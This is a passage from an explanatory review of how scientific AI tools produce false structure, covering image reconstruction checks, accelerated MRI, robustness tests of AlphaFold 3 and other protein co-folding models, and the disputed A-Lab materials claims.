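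Li and colleagues tested CHEM on astronomical deconvolution, which removes the blur that a telescope adds to an image. They trained three kinds of network on 10,000 galaxy images from CANDELS, a survey of distant galaxies. A U-Net trained to minimise squared error produced distinct textures that were absent from the true images, and CHEM highlighted them. The other two, SUNet and Learnlets, produced no noticeable hallucinations. Size does not explain the difference, because SUNet has about 99 million adjustable values, the U-Net 7.8 million and Learnlets only 22,000. The U-Net and Learnlets had similar average squared errors, so comparing those errors alone would not have shown that the U-Net invented more structure.

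As the U-Net trained, its loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, kept falling, but its CHEM score began to rise after a certain point. The same happened with SUNet after about 200 passes through the training images, while Learnlets remained stable over the 300 passes that the researchers compared. They call this a trade-off between accuracy and hallucination but do not identify its cause. In a separate test on enlarging ordinary photographs, diffusion posterior sampling did well on average squared error but worse on CHEM, mainly because a few images had very high scores.

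CHEM and the null-space hallucination map of Bhadra and colleagues mostly flag different places. Li and colleagues compared them on one galaxy image, using three types of wavelet. Of the pixels that either method ranked in its top 1%, only 3–5% were in the top 1% for both, though this is 6 to 11 times the overlap expected by chance. The map shows errors that the data could not have prevented, and these can easily differ from the errors CHEM shows, which are unusual for the network.

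### Independent halves and Einstein from noise

Another strategy is to make two images from separate data and see whether they agree. Fourier ring correlation measures the agreement at each level of detail. A computer splits both images into spatial frequencies and groups the frequencies into rings, from coarse to fine. For each ring, it calculates

FRC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²),

where F₁ and F₂ are the strengths of the same frequency in the two images, the asterisk denotes the complex conjugate, and the sums run over all the frequencies in the ring. If a ring has two frequencies, with strengths 2 and 1 in one image and 2 and −1 in the other, the correlation is (4 − 1)/(√5 × √5) = 0.6. Identical images give 1, and unrelated ones give values near 0.

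Microscopists usually estimate resolution by comparing two images of the same object with independent noise. They correlate the Fourier transforms of the two images over rings, each covering a narrow band of spatial frequencies. The correlation is high at low frequencies, which carry coarse structure, and falls at the highest frequencies, where noise dominates. The frequency at which it drops below a set threshold indicates the resolution of the images.

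This works only if the two images are independent. In cryo-electron microscopy, scientists freeze many copies of a molecule and average thousands of very noisy pictures of them. A computer first has to align the pictures, often by matching them to a template. Henderson (2013), in *Avoiding the pitfalls of single particle cryo-electron microscopy*, illustrated the danger of matching to a template with a photograph of Albert Einstein. If a computer aligns 1,000 images of pure noise to the photograph and averages them, Einstein's face appears, although it was in none of them. Henderson raised the example in a dispute over a published structure of an HIV surface protein. The researchers who published the structure rejected the criticism.

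The face appears because the computer keeps each noise image in the position that happens to match the photograph best. If it tries 1,000 independent positions, the best match will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. Averaging 1,000 of these images preserves the match, because every image now correlates positively with the photograph. The match to any unrelated pattern shrinks by a factor of √1,000, to about 0.03 standard deviations.

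To guard against this, microscopists randomly divide the pictures into two halves and build a structure from each half independently. Patterns from noise should then differ between the two structures. But if the computer aligned both halves to the same photograph of Einstein, both structures would show his face and correlate strongly.

A trained network can add the same false structure to reconstructions from both halves of a scan. Suppose each half measures the sum of two values in an object. For a uniform object (2, 2), both halves give a reading of about 4. If the network always turns that reading into something close to (3, 1), both reconstructions contain the same false contrast and agree almost perfectly. Splitting the data makes the noise in the two halves independent, but the network's prior still affects both reconstructions. Using two networks trained on the same images wouldn't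 fully solve this, because they would share much of that prior.

### Comparing the output with a full scan

*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses Fourier ring correlation to compare a network's output with a reference image. A classical method produces the reference from a full scan, so the reference does not share the network's prior. The two images are compared one small patch at a time because a false detail in one corner would hardly affect a correlation over the whole image.

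Each patch's correlation curve starts high and falls as the frequency increases from coarse to fine detail. The software finds the frequency at which the curve drops below a fixed correlation, such as 0.5. Experts first mark some patches that contain hallucinations, and the researchers set a cut-off just above the highest frequency at which any of these patches' curves drops. The software then flags every new patch whose curve drops at or before the cut-off.

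In the main experiment, a network enlarged computed tomography (CT) images that the researchers had shrunk by a factor of four. The shrunken images keep roughly the lowest 25% of the frequency range, and the final cut-off was at about 32%. The method therefore tests for errors just beyond the frequencies that the data determine, where the network starts to fill in missing detail.

The test set had 188 images, divided into 12,032 patches. On images of the same smooth type as the training images, the method flagged 451 patches, or 3.7%. On out-of-distribution images, made from the same scans with sharper processing, it flagged 787, or 6.5%. The experts had marked only three kinds of error, but the method also found others. In one, the network had turned fat into what looked like air, which could mislead a radiologist because air in the wrong place is a warning sign. The marked examples came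 from the same patient as the test images, so the experiment does not show how well the cut-off would work for other patients.

A second network scored better on standard measures of image quality, but the method flagged more of its patches, 4.2% of the smooth ones and 7.5% of the sharp ones. Kc and colleagues say that the network may have hallucinated more or that the method may have raised more false alarms.

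The results for simple methods show that a flagged patch does not necessarily contain invented structure. Bicubic enlargement interpolates between neighbouring pixels and has no learned prior, yet 37% of its smooth patches were flagged, ten times the share for the first network. Its images are blurred, and blur also lowers the correlation. In a smaller MRI test, on 196 patches from four brain images, the detection method flagged 31% of patches when the researchers converted the incomplete data directly into an image, 22% for a U-Net and 21% for total variation. The percentages therefore measure failure to recover detail, and someone has to look at the flagged patches to find out whether the processing blurred the detail, removed it or replaced it with something false.

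A medical officer who reviewed the flagged MRI patches with the researchers found real anomalies in the great majority. But the method also misses errors. In the CT images, it did not flag several visible hallucinations in one slice and caught them only in neighbouring slices. In one MRI image, neither this method nor the null-space hallucination map flagged a brain fold that the U-Net had distorted. Kc and colleagues did not count all the errors in the test images, so the share that the method catches is unknown.

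The results also depend heavily on the cut-off. For a third network, which reconstructed a CT image from only 36 viewing angles, the method flagged nothing at a cut-off of 32% of the frequency range. At 48%, with smaller patches, it flagged several regions, and a comparison with the full scan confirmed errors in the bowel and muscle. The method also needs a full scan as its reference, so a hospital cannot use it for a patient who has had only a fast scan.

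### Keeping whole letters out of the network's view

Sometimes there can be no reference to check a network's output against. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into charcoal, and most of the remaining rolls would fall apart if anyone opened them. The Vesuvius Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, offers prizes for reading them from X-ray scans. The ink is nearly invisible in the scans, so contestants train networks to recognise its faint texture. A network whose input covered whole letters could learn the Greek alphabet and fill in letters that the scan does not support.

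The organisers reduced this risk by discouraging input windows larger than 0.5 × 0.5 millimetres (64 × 64 pixels in their standard scans), which is much smaller than a letter. The network never receives a whole letter, so it cannot learn letter shapes and reproduce them. It predicts only whether there is ink at a particular spot, and letters appear when a program combines thousands of these predictions.

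Papyrologists then read the assembled images. For the 2023 grand prize, they had to be able to read at least 85% of the characters in each of four 140-character passages. Earlier that year, two contestants working separately had found the same word, *porphyras* ("purple"), in the same part of a scroll. Coherent Greek is strong evidence that the ink is real, because false specks of ink would very rarely form words and sentences. It is weaker evidence for a single damaged letter, where the network may have mistaken a crack or fibre for ink and a reader who knows Greek may supply the missing stroke. Knowledge of letters can also enter through the training data if the people labelling the ink guess at the letters.

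### Scanning the patient again

Doctors can often scan a patient again. Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product, lets hospitals record less data in each MRI scan. Siemens Healthineers describes it as a deep learning reconstruction from raw data to image. *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans* describes a protocol for imaging the hippocampus in which the product shortened a scan from 3 minutes 51 seconds to 2 minutes 37 seconds.

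Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared accelerated Deep Resolve Boost scans of the brain with standard ones in *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for neuroradiology* (2026). According to the results quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases and at least as good as in the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences, the separate types of scan that make up an MRI examination. Yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and the grey matter deep inside the brain, and existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less clearly outlined.

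In two patients, new artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for signs of disease. The researchers checked other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution three-dimensional images, and found no lesions at those locations. This check is stronger than splitting one scan in half, because each sequence records different data and is sensitive to different tissue properties. But it is not always conclusive, since a real lesion may be visible in one sequence and not in another. A network that reconstructs both sequences could also make similar mistakes in both.

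Iagaru and colleagues cite the study as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. But the 84.8% figure refers to artefacts, which include any visible flaw, even one a radiologist would recognise at once, so it is not a hallucination rate. Some artefacts may also have come from the faster recording or patient movement rather than the network. Haller et al. (2025) warn in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* that lesions may be invented or disappear at very high acceleration.

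Comparisons of paired scans can miss invented structure if they record only readers' opinions of the images. In *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences*, two neuroradiologists rated conventional and accelerated scans of the eye sockets of 25 patients without knowing which was which. The accelerated scans generally had sharper edges, and the readers were about equally confident of detecting lesions in both. But a reader can be as confident about a sharp false lesion as about a real one, so counting invented lesions would require independent evidence of which lesions the patients had.

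## Do protein structure models follow physics?

Unlike image reconstruction, which starts from a measurement of the object, a protein structure model starts only from a description of the molecule's chemical make-up. Until someone does an experiment, there are no recorded data to compare its output with, so the main check is whether the output makes physical sense.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. Each amino acid in the chain, called a residue, has the same backbone and one of 20 side chains, which differ in size, charge and attraction to water. Physical forces between the atoms determine how the chain folds and which smaller molecules, called ligands, bind to it. If a model has learned those forces, its predictions should change when the forces do. Two research groups tested this by altering proteins and ligands in ways that should destroy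 the fold or the binding, and found that the predictions often stayed the same.

### From a sequence to atomic positions

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of a protein together with its ligands, a task researchers call co-folding. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. The software first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together across the relatives, the residues there are probably in contact. A network uses this alignment, the protein's sequence and a description of the ligand's bonds to build a table of information about every pair of residues and ligand atoms. A diffusion model then places all the atoms at random and uses the table to move them in small steps towards a plausible structure.

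The developers trained the diffusion model by adding noise to structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures, and having the network recover the original positions. Removing a little noise requires information about local chemistry, such as bond lengths, while removing a lot requires information about the overall shape.

AlphaFold 2 needed training penalties for physically impossible geometry. AlphaFold 3 doesn't need them, because diffusion produces sharp local detail even where the network is uncertain about the position of a whole region. Its predictions still contain some impossible geometry. Atoms occasionally overlap, and in a benchmark of 428 protein–ligand complexes, 4.4% of predictions had the wrong handedness somewhere in the molecule.

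AlphaFold also gives each part of the structure a confidence score called pLDDT, which estimates how that part would score on the local distance difference test (LDDT). The test compares the distances between an atom and its neighbours in the prediction with those in the true structure, and finds what share are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre). The LDDT score is the average of the four shares. If an atom has four neighbours and the predicted distances are wrong by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 Å, the shares are 25%, 50%, 75% and 75%, and the score is 56 out of 100.

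The true structure of a new protein is unknown, so a separate part of the network estimates the score. It learned to do this during training, when the software could compare complete predictions with experimental structures. Researchers usually treat a pLDDT above 70 as high confidence and above 90 as very high.

### Invented order in disordered regions

Some proteins, and long stretches of many others, have no fixed structure. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 could predict compact, plausible-looking structure in these disordered regions. They called this hallucination and described it as the biggest problem with using a diffusion model.

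AlphaFold 2 usually predicts disordered regions as long, loose ribbons, which users can easily recognise. AlphaFold 3's developers added predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2 to the training data so that AlphaFold 3 would produce similar ribbons. This greatly reduced hallucinations in these regions, and those that remain usually have very low confidence. The added predictions give the model no physical information about why a region is disordered.

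AlphaFold 2 also makes this kind of error. *Fold or flop*, a 2026 assessment of its predictions, examined 273 proteins that have experimentally confirmed disordered regions but no experimental structure. In some groups of these proteins, AlphaFold 2 predicted regular structure, mostly long helices, for up to 80% of the disordered residues. Standard quality scores did not distinguish the false helices from real ones.

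Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, compared AlphaFold 3's predictions with experimental records for 72 mostly disordered proteins and classed 22% of the residues as hallucinations. This figure overstates the amount of invented structure because it includes errors in both directions. They treated any confidence score (pLDDT) above 70 as a prediction of order and any lower score as a prediction of disorder, so a low score for an ordered residue counted as a hallucination even though it only indicates low confidence. A further 10% of residues scored above 70 although experiments had found them disordered, but these residues can take on a structure in some conditions, such as when bound to a partner, and the prediction may show that state.

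### Destroying the binding site

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged side chains help hold the negatively charged ATP in the binding site. All four models put ATP in the right place in the normal protein. The typical distance between predicted and experimental atom positions ranged from 0.2 Å for AlphaFold 3 to 2.2 Å for RoseTTAFold All-Atom.

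Masters and colleagues then replaced all 11 residues whose side chains lie within 3.5 Å of the ATP. They did this in three ways:

- **Glycine** has almost no side chain, so this change removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. All four models still predicted the same binding position.
- **Phenylalanine** has a bulky, water-repelling ring, and 11 of these rings should fill the site. RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still put ATP entirely inside it. The other two models adapted somewhat but still favoured the original site.
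- **Dissimilar residues** differ as much as possible from the originals in polarity p and volume v. The researchers measured the difference as √((Δp/σₚ)² + (Δv/σᵥ)²), where each σ is a standard deviation. Positively charged lysine, for example, became glycine. The models again left ATP in the original site.

In several of the predictions with phenylalanine or dissimilar residues, atoms of the protein and the ligand overlapped, which is physically impossible.

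The models' training data included CDK2 bound to ATP, so the researchers repeated the tests on the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex that was not in the data. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 predicted almost the same position for the inhibitor after every change. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced it even in the normal protein. CDK2 and MEK1 are both kinases, a family with many structures in the Protein Data Bank. The models therefore could not have memorized the MEK1 complex, but they could still have been relying on what kinases usually look like.

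A larger test used AlphaFold 3 alone on 285 complexes. Among predictions with confidence above 80, 78% placed the ligand within 2 Å of its true position when the protein was unaltered. After the three kinds of disruption, 42–52% still placed it there, so AlphaFold 3 responded to the changes in many cases. But the confidence score could not be used to identify the predictions that failed to respond, because the share that kept the original position was similar at every confidence level.

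Masters and colleagues think the likely cause is the alignment of related proteins. CDK2 has about 300 residues, so a database search still finds the same relatives after 11 of them change, and much of the model's input stays the same.

They also ran physical simulations to estimate whether ATP would still bind to the altered proteins. They used funnel metadynamics, which drives a ligand in and out of the binding site and calculates how likely it is to be bound. ATP was bound 61% of the time in normal CDK2, 42% with glycine, and never with phenylalanine or dissimilar residues. With glycine, ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and nothing blocks the site, so the glycine predictions are weak evidence against the models, even though they look like the most striking failure. The other two changes are much better tests. The simulations are also approximate, since they left ATP unbound 39%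 of the time in normal CDK2, which is known to bind it, and the researchers did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory.

### Changing the ligand

In another set of tests, Masters and colleagues kept the protein the same and altered the ligand. Glucose binds to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase mainly through hydrogen bonds from the sugar's alcohol groups. The researchers blocked these groups one at a time by adding methyl groups, which also make the molecule bulkier. In the simulations, the chance of binding fell from 91% to 81% with one methyl group, 6% with two and zero with three or more.

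AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the ligand out of its pocket as the number of methyl groups rose, though it stayed nearby. Boltz-1 kept even the fully methylated ligand close to the original site. Chai-1 moved the ligand away after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but in their own simulation the ligand with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 probably moved it too early.

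The last test replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with neutral groups or with one, two or three positively charged ones. The positively charged binding site should repel the positive groups, and in the simulations none of the positively charged ligands took up ATP's original position. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand only when its charge reached +3, and then only partly. RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly moved it at all. Chai-1 was the model most sensitive to methyl groups but one of the least sensitive to charge, which would be hard to explain if it had learned general rules about the forces between atoms.

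### Changing up to 70% of the protein

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, tested whether AlphaFold 3's predicted fold depends on the protein's own sequence. They used 200 proteins whose structures appeared after the model's training cut-off, half with a single chain and half with several. In each half, 50 proteins had a relative in the training data with at least 30% sequence similarity, and 50 did not.

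For each protein, the researchers replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and then 70% of the residues with the most disruptive substitutes, such as large polar residues in place of small water-repelling ones. They concentrated the changes near the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to form the protein's core. Targeting buried residues directly gave almost the same results. They used the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, to compare each prediction with AlphaFold 3's prediction for the unaltered protein. A score of at least 0.5 usually means two structures have the same fold.

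Single-chain proteins on average kept the same predicted fold when 40% of their residues were replaced, and so did more than 40% of the multi-chain proteins. Predictions generally lost the original fold only when 70% of residues were replaced. The predicted contacts between chains were much more sensitive, and about half were wrong by the time 20% of residues were replaced. Results were similar for proteins with and without relatives in the training data.

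Deleting residues usually damages a real protein more than replacing them. But when the researchers deleted 10% of the residues, the predicted fold stayed the same for the great majority of single-chain proteins.

In the replacement tests, Feldman and colleagues changed the protein's sequence but kept the original alignment of its relatives, so the alignment could have explained these results too. When they generated new alignments from the altered sequences, the predictions changed slightly less than before.

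They also ran the tests on ESMFold, which uses no alignment and learned from sequences by filling in hidden residues. Its predictions for single-chain proteins changed sharply between 20% and 40% replacement. For one protein at 40%, the TM-score was 0.75 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.29 for ESMFold. However, ESMFold is less accurate on normal proteins, and nobody has established whether its new structures for the altered proteins are right.

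### What an unchanged prediction shows

Feldman and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 3 may rely heavily on memorised structures instead of physical principles. An unchanged prediction does not prove this, because the model may have had no way to output the right answer. Almost all its training examples are stable, natural proteins. It must place every atom it receives and has no output that means "this chain does not fold" or "this ligand does not bind".

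In effect, the model learned to predict a protein's structure on the assumption that someone could determine it. Suppose an altered ligand spends one ten-thousandth of its time in the old binding site, one hundred-thousandth at each of a few other places on the protein, and the rest floating free. It hardly ever binds, but when it does, it is most often in the old site. A model with perfect physics could therefore place it there.

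This defence does not cover every failure. Overlapping atoms are wrong whether or not the ligand binds, and in other cases the right answer was an ordinary structure that the model could have produced. Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 predicts a closed shape for E3 ubiquitin ligases, a class of enzymes, even when no ligand is present and the enzymes are naturally open. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn* (Hasyim, 2026) cites studies in which co-folding models put ligands that bind elsewhere on a protein into its main binding site.

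Fold-switching proteins, which can take on two different folds, should be another such case. Feldman and colleagues altered 15 of them at positions known to affect switching. The predictions stayed close to the original until the 40% level, with an average TM-score of 0.63. But the researchers chose disruptive substitutes, which may not be the mutations that cause a switch in the laboratory. They also did not measure how the altered proteins fold, so the test does not establish that the second fold was correct.

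The tests also cannot show whether a network has not learned physics or has learned some but gives other evidence more weight. In nature, proteins with very different sequences often share a fold, because natural selection removes most mutations that would destroy it. Inferring a protein's fold from its relatives is therefore usually correct, but the inference fails for artificial mutations, which natural selection has not filtered. Family resemblance is thus a spurious correlation in these tests, even if the network has also learned some physics.

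Hasyim looked for learned physics more directly in Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. Physics determines how much time a real protein spends in each of the shapes it moves between. Hasyim examined how likely the model is to produce each shape, including rare ones. If a shape has probability p, ordinary sampling needs about 1/p runs to produce it once, which is impractical when p is tiny. Hasyim's method keeps the first part of a diffusion run, changes the random noise in the rest, and accepts the new result with probability min(1, e^(V(old) − V(new))). V is an artificial penalty that grows for shapes the search has already visited, which pushes it toward new ones. The method then corrects for the penalty to recover the model's own probabilities.

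Boltz-2 produced physically reasonable shape changes, but it favoured shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim concludes that the model has both learned physics and memorised examples. This fits the mixed results of Masters and colleagues, in which some models moved a ligand once its charge or bulk became extreme.

### Confidence scores as a safeguard

In *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, Rathkopf (2025) argues that scientists can manage such errors even if they cannot eliminate them. The dangerous hallucinations, which Rathkopf calls corrosive, are those that change scientists' conclusions and that nobody can anticipate. Rathkopf's example of neutralising them is AlphaFold 3, where training guided by physical theory prevents many errors and confidence scores warn users about the rest. Filtering out errors makes the whole process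 more reliable, even if nobody can explain how the network reaches its answers.

The first part of the argument does not fit AlphaFold 3 well. Rathkopf describes training penalties for overlapping atoms and unrealistic bonds, but Abramson and colleagues dropped these penalties after AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 learns chemistry from examples, and its developers penalise overlaps only when they rank finished predictions. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes an option in the Boltz models that applies some physics earlier, by adding simple forces such as repulsion between atoms while the structure is forming. This can discourage overlaps, but it does not show whether a ligand binds at all.

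A trained part of the network estimates pLDDT. Rathkopf instead describes it as a measure of agreement between repeated predictions, reasoning that hallucinations vary from run to run. Agreement would be a poor substitute because it would miss errors that recur in every run. Gopalan and Narayanan generated 15 predictions for each of their disordered proteins, using three random seeds, and found that the confidence scores hardly varied.

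For natural proteins, the scores do track real accuracy, so they could still be useful. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold 2's predictions for 102 proteins with electron density maps, which crystallographers calculate from X-ray measurements to show where the atoms are. The researchers had made the maps using AlphaFold predictions as a starting point and without using the structures in the Protein Data Bank, so any bias in the maps would probably favour AlphaFold.

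The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, against 0.86 for the structures in the Protein Data Bank. Part of the gap came from gradual distortion across the molecule, and correcting for it raised the correlation to 0.67. Errors in the position of each residue's central carbon atom depended strongly on confidence. The last row of the table compares pairs of crystal structures of the same protein with the molecules packed differently, which shows how much real structures vary.

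| pLDDT | Median error | More than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal forms of one protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

A residue with a score below 70 is nearly eight times as likely to be badly misplaced as one with a score above 90. But 86% of the residues in the sample scored above 90. Multiplying each band's error rate by its share of residues shows that about two-thirds of the large errors were in the top band, where a user would be least likely to look for them.

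Checks of local geometry would not have found many of these errors. The predictions had fewer unusual side-chain arrangements than the experimental structures (0.2% versus 1.5%). Yet among side chains with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% differed from the experimental structure and 7% clearly contradicted the density map, compared with 6% and 2% in pairs of crystal structures. Residues important enough to be named in the original publications were as likely to contradict the map as any others.

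Even so, most of the predictions were close enough to help crystallographers. X-ray data alone do not determine a structure, and one way to supply the missing information is to start from a similar model. *AlphaFold two years on*, a 2024 review, reports that AlphaFold predictions worked as starting models for 208 of 215 structures on which earlier attempts with other starting models had probably failed. Crystallographers can then use the X-ray measurements to correct the prediction.

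Feldman and colleagues compared predictions from AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 with experimental structures of 100 proteins that had no close relatives in the training data. The best of five candidate structures had the highest overall confidence score only about 25% of the time for AlphaFold 3 and at most 35% for AlphaFold 2, compared with 20% expected by chance. The candidates were usually almost identical, so choosing the wrong one lowered AlphaFold 3's TM-score by only 0.01 on average, although the largest drop was 0.17.

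The researchers also found that AlphaFold 3 was more confident when the training archive contained a similar structure. They concluded that its confidence score reflects this familiarity more than accuracy, but their figures suggest otherwise. For single-chain proteins without close relatives in the training data, confidence had a correlation of 0.59 with accuracy and 0.51 with the similarity of the best match in the archive. For multi-chain proteins, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.43. A good confidence score should also depend somewhat on familiarity, since models tend to be more accurate on familiar structures.

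The scores are least reliable for altered proteins. When Feldman and colleagues replaced 20% of the residues as disruptively as they could, AlphaFold 3's average score was still 0.62, above the usual high-confidence threshold of 0.6. Deletions had a stronger effect, lowering the average to 0.48 when 10% of the residues were missing.

Rathkopf's argument therefore holds fairly well for natural proteins but poorly for mutated proteins and modified ligands, which are common in drug research and protein engineering. The experiments make these errors less corrosive by Rathkopf's definition, because scientists now know that predictions for heavily altered molecules need a separate check. But scientists still cannot tell which of those predictions are wrong. Masters and colleagues found no pattern in protein family, number of training examples, binding site size or ligand properties that separated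 the failures from the successes. They recommend counting overlapping atoms as a quick first check, followed by physical simulations or experiments before anyone relies on a prediction for an important decision.

### Designing proteins by hallucination

Some protein designers call one of their deliberate methods "hallucination". They start with a random sequence, run a structure model on it, and keep changing the sequence until the model confidently predicts a structure with the properties they want. BindCraft, a tool for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, uses AlphaFold to calculate which changes would improve the design. The result is a proposed protein that does not yet exist, so there is nothing for it to misrepresent until a laboratory makes the protein.

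A search for sequences with high confidence scores also finds some that would not fold as predicted. If one random sequence in 1,000 scored highly and folded as predicted, while one in 100 scored highly but did not, ten of every eleven high-scoring sequences would fail. Feldman and colleagues cite evidence that a significant share of high-confidence designs fail in the laboratory, and suggest that AlphaFold's insensitivity to mutations contributes. If changing the sequence hardly affects the predicted structure, the model gives the designer little guidance about which changes to make. Their experiments do not measure how large this effect is, because they tested natural proteins with many relatives, which constrain the prediction, and a newly invented protein has none.

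Designers test their proteins by making them, checking that they fold, and measuring whether they bind. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,766 laboratory-tested designs for binding proteins. Scores based on physical forces helped separate the successes from the failures, even when the analysts already had the structure models' confidence scores. The failures are also valuable as examples of proteins that do not bind, which the Protein Data Bank almost entirely lacks. Feldman and colleagues propose training future models on unstable and misfolded proteins for the same reason.

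## Predicted crystals and the X-ray evidence

Chemists can test a predicted crystal by making it and measuring the product, usually with X-ray diffraction, but the results are easy to misread. Critics later disputed the experimental evidence behind two prominent announcements of materials found with AI, from the A-Lab in 2023 and Microsoft's MatterGen in 2025. Each dispute involves three separate questions: whether the laboratory made the predicted compound, whether the compound is new, and whether it is useful.

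### Two elements on one site

A crystal repeats a small block of atoms, called the unit cell, in every direction. In table salt (NaCl), some sites in the cell hold sodium and the others hold chlorine. If potassium replaces some of the sodium, the two metals share the same sites at random, which is called compositional disorder. The proportions can vary continuously from pure NaCl to pure KCl, a series called a solid solution. Crystallographers describe a shared site by its occupancy, for example 70% sodium and 30% potassium.

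Two metals can also form an ordered crystal, in which each metal occupies its own sites. An ordered crystal usually has a larger or less symmetrical unit cell than a disordered one.

The quantum-chemical calculations behind most materials databases require a definite atom at every site, so they cannot directly represent a site that holds an average of 0.7 sodium atoms. The Materials Project, a large database of computed materials, therefore stores ordered structures even for materials that are disordered in reality. If magnesium and nickel equally share eight sites, for example, there are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways to arrange four atoms of each. Many are equivalent by symmetry, but each distinct arrangement can become a separate database entry, although researchers would find only one disordered material in the laboratory.

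A program that compares structures site by site may fail to match such an entry to the known disordered compound and label the entry as new. A generative model trained on these entries learns to produce ordered crystals and cannot output a shared site. The false order is arguably not a hallucination by Rathkopf's definition, because the model reproduces a simplification in its training data.

### What a powder pattern can show

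To identify a product, a chemist grinds it to powder and directs X-rays of a single wavelength λ at it. Planes of atoms a distance d apart reflect strongly only at angles θ where λ = 2d sin θ, because the waves from successive planes are then in step. The detector records a series of peaks, each at an angle 2θ from the incoming beam. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell. Their heights depend on which atoms are on which sites, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

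Rietveld refinement is the standard way to analyse the pattern. The chemist starts by guessing which compounds the powder contains and supplying a structure for each. Software calculates the pattern that this mixture would produce and compares it with the measured one. It then adjusts the cell sizes, atomic positions, occupancies and amounts of each compound until the fit stops improving. A common measure of fit is χ², the average squared misfit relative to the misfit expected from noise. A value near 1 means that noise alone could explain the remaining differences.

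A guessed structure can fit the X-ray data well and still be wrong, just as an image can be consistent with its data and still contain false detail. The powder contains crystals in every orientation, so three-dimensional information is reduced to a one-dimensional pattern of overlapping peaks, and different structures can produce the same pattern. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that anyone who claims a new material must show that known compounds explain the data less well.

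Ordering often adds peaks that the disordered version lacks. But if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons, such as tin with 50 and antimony with 51, the extra peaks may be too weak to detect.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab, run by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, uses robots to mix powders, heat them and measure the products. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) originally reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets were Materials Project entries with no counterpart in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of experimentally determined structures.

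A neural network trained on 200 simulated variations of each candidate compound's X-ray pattern identified the products. To estimate confidence, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of its connections switched off, and counted how many gave the same answer. A second program, which Szymanski and colleagues had trained on eight patterns from a single compound, then performed Rietveld refinement. The lab stopped work on a target compound once that compound made up more than half of the product.

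The network's only pattern for the target was calculated from the ordered structure. A disordered version of that structure can have nearly the same pattern, so the network could easily identify it as the target. Agreement among the 100 versions of the network would not reveal the mistake, because they all learned from the same candidates.

Leeman and colleagues examined the 36 syntheses in which the target reportedly made up more than half of the product, including two that people had completed by hand. In 24 of them, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and the data contained no evidence of order. They also found that the fit was very poor in 18 cases, that the fitted structure differed from the prediction in eight, and that the compound was correctly identified but already known in three. Some syntheses had several of these problems. Leeman and colleagues concluded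 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

One target, Mg₃NiO₄, was predicted to have magnesium and nickel on separate sites. That structure has planes 4.203 Å apart, so with the usual X-ray wavelength of 1.54 Å, sin θ = 1.54/(2 × 4.203) = 0.183, and there should be a peak at 2θ = 21.1°. In the disordered version, where the two metals share sites at random, reflections from neighbouring layers cancel and the peak disappears. The measured pattern had no peak at that angle.

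The product nevertheless had the right composition. In the known solid solution of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, the edge of the unit cell shrinks roughly in proportion to the nickel content, from 4.214 Å in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 Å in pure nickel oxide. The product's edge was 4.203 Å, so it had shrunk by 0.011 Å, about a quarter of the full 0.042 Å. About a quarter of the metal atoms were therefore nickel, as the formula requires, but the nickel atoms were in random places.

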